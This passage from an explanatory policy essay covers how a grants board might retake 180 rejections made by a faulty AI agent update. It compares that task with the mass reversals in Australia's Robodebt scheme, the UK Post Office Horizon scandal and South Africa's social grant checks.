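If some of the seven projects have already started, members face a slightly different question. Someone who opposed an award in June might reasonably support continuing a half-finished project in December, when stopping it would waste the money already spent. If the board ends a project, it should at least pay for work the grant-holder did in good faith.

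### Retaking the faulty update's cases

The second case takes much more work. A fresh officer needs about 45 minutes for each of the 180 rejections, compared with the ten minutes allowed for an ordinary confirmation, because she has to assess the whole application without the agent's summary and write her own reasons:

> 180 × 45 minutes = 8,100 minutes = 135 hours

The 60 applications that the agent sent on to the board also need a check, since some might have failed under the sound version. Board members will read these anyway, so a ten-minute check of each against the basic criteria should be enough. This adds ten hours, bringing the total to 145 hours, or just over 18 eight-hour days. If the officer started on day 31 and did nothing else, she would finish on day 49, a day before screening ends.

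Without the search by model version, the board would have to retake all 900 rejections, which would take 675 hours.

Suppose instead that the fault comes to light only after the board has committed the round's money, and the officer finds that 20 of the 180 should have gone to the board. If the board funds one in three of the applications it sees, about seven of these 20 applicants probably missed out on a grant, though nobody can know which seven until the board considers them. The board could pay for the extra awards in several ways:

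- It could use a reserve, if it had kept back enough money for seven or so awards until the deadline for challenges passed.
- It could use next year's budget, which would reduce the chances of next year's applicants, who had nothing to do with the fault.
- It could take money back from people who would not have won a grant without the fault. This is the least attractive option, because they did nothing wrong and may have spent it.

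A reserve is the fairest solution, but it delays some good projects even in years when nothing goes wrong. Losing a project they had started would probably hurt this year's grant-holders more than a slightly smaller budget would hurt next year's applicants, so the board should use next year's money before it takes any back.

The applicants may not also have a right to compensation. Many legal systems do not award damages just because a public decision was unlawful. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) quotes South Africa's Constitutional Court as saying that a breach of administrative justice ordinarily leads to public law remedies, such as an order to retake the decision, rather than private law ones. The board could still offer to pay for a second application, if it has the power to make voluntary payments.

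### Three mass reversals

The best evidence on reversing large numbers of decisions comes from cases that involved conventional software or fixed rules, not AI agents.

#### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money to the welfare system. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* explains that the scheme used averaged income from the tax office to work out what people should have received each fortnight. For example, someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would average A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would then count income for months when they had none and had properly claimed benefits, and the government would demand some of those benefits back.

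The government cancelled or refunded A$1.76 billion in debts. According to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*, most of the refunds covered by the first settlement came in late 2020. The Federal Court approved that settlement in June 2021. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the government agreed to pay A$112 million in interest, not to pursue invalid debts, and to accept court declarations that some of its decisions were not validly made.

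The claimants' lawyers appealed after a royal commission uncovered new information, and the government agreed to a second settlement. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* reports that this information included evidence that officials had tried to mislead investigations into the scheme. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. People who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, while payments based on individual assessment are due to start in mid-2028, about nine years after the scheme ended.

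SBS estimates that the scheme affected about 450,000 people and that about 125,000 registered for the new settlement, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. Not everyone affected was eligible, so the gap does not show how many people missed out, but people had to register to be paid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) told recipients that they would lose their claim if they did not register by 6 March 2026, though the administrators accepted late registrations until May.

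The total cost of redress is about A$2.4 billion, more than the A$1.7 billion the scheme was meant to recover. Some of the harm could not be repaired. The scheme has been linked to several suicides, and Felicity Button, one of those affected, told reporters that "we can never compensate for that".

#### Horizon

Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK's Post Office. Its faults made money appear to be missing from branches, and Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. Courts overturned some convictions one at a time, but this was slow, and many people were too worn down to start another case.

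Parliament then quashed the remaining convictions through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland passed its own law. The Act applies to certain offences of dishonesty, such as theft and false accounting, allegedly committed in connection with Post Office work while the person's branch was using Horizon. No one has to prove that Horizon caused their conviction. Ministers accepted that quashing convictions in bulk might clear some guilty people, because individual review would have left many innocent people waiting.

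The Act quashed the convictions it covered on the day it took effect, in May 2024, but compensation has taken much longer. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, the schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people by 30 September 2026 and had settled 87% of the claims received. Most of these people were never convicted, including branch managers who had paid the supposed shortfalls out of their own money. The scheme for people whose convictions Parliament quashed accounts for £319 million, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026), and closes to new claims in July 2027.

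*Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) argues that the compensation process has been slow and adversarial, mainly because of the Post Office's approach. Later, in October 2026, the government announced independent reviews for people whose claims had failed for lack of evidence, and for people who had accepted a fixed sum and now thought it too low. The schemes are also expensive to run. *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026) puts the legal costs of administration alone at £126.1 million, nearly 8% of the compensation paid by the end of July.

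#### South Africa's social grants

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for adults with little or no income. It pays R370 a month to about eight million people. The social security agency checks applicants against government databases and their bank accounts. In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria declared the regulations behind both checks invalid.

Judge Leonard Twala found that the databases were often out of date, so people could lose the grant because of a job or student loan that had ended. The bank check treated every deposit as income. An applicant who received R700 from a neighbour to pass on to someone else would exceed the monthly limit of R624 and lose the grant. She could appeal, but the regulations did not let her submit new evidence, so she could not show whose money it was. The judge struck down that restriction too.

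*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, at the appeal, the campaigners who brought the case claimed that the database checks had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals failed. Even if the 99% figure is accurate, it does not show that the first decisions were nearly all correct, because an appeal body that cannot look at new evidence would reject most appeals even if many of those decisions were wrong.

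The ruling declared the rules invalid, let people apply in person and gave the government four months to produce plans for late payments and for raising the grant. The government had wanted about two years. The ruling did not order the agency to reconsider past refusals, and the campaigners had not asked for that.

None of this has reached applicants yet. Twala gave the government leave to appeal, and in South Africa an appeal normally suspends the order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026, and Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that it had not given judgment by 25 November. The government has also put off its replacement for the grant until the court rules. The cost of complying helps explain the appeal, since the government told the High Court that a narrower definition of income could cost up to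 R60 billion more a year.

### What carries over to agents

Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, argues in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the risks in the South African case could recur wherever AI systems make decisions, because many such systems are likely to include similar automated checks. An agent that read the same outdated databases would make many of the same mistakes, and might give more persuasive explanations for them.

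Reviewing the decisions for all 450,000 people affected by Robodebt individually, at 45 minutes each, would take about 337,500 hours, or roughly 200 people working for a year. This is why governments reverse decisions in bulk. Whether an institution should do the same depends on the consequences of reversing too many. Cancelling a debt that someone did owe costs the state some money, but giving grants to all 180 applicants in the faulty batch would use up money that better projects need. The grants board therefore has to read each application, and 180 is few enough to make that practical.

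Agents would make the largest reversals harder in one respect. Robodebt applied a known formula, so anyone with the right income records could redo the calculation and get a definite answer. An agent that judges whether a project is weak doesn't follow such a formula, and its errors may differ from case to case. Rerunning the cases on a sound model could help an institution decide which to look at first, but a person would still have to decide each one. A benefits office that used an agent on Robodebt's scale might instead have to reverse every refusal from the faulty version and accept that some people would receive money they were not entitled to.

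The institution should also start the reversal itself. Robodebt claimants had to register, and former branch managers had to find evidence of losses from years earlier. The grants board already has the list of affected applicants and their forms, so it has little reason to make them apply for a reversal.

Finally, the first remedy may need correcting. Australia reopened its Robodebt settlement because of facts that emerged after the court had approved it, and the UK is reviewing payments that people had already accepted. The grants board should therefore keep its records of the faulty update until the deadline for challenging the new decisions has also passed.
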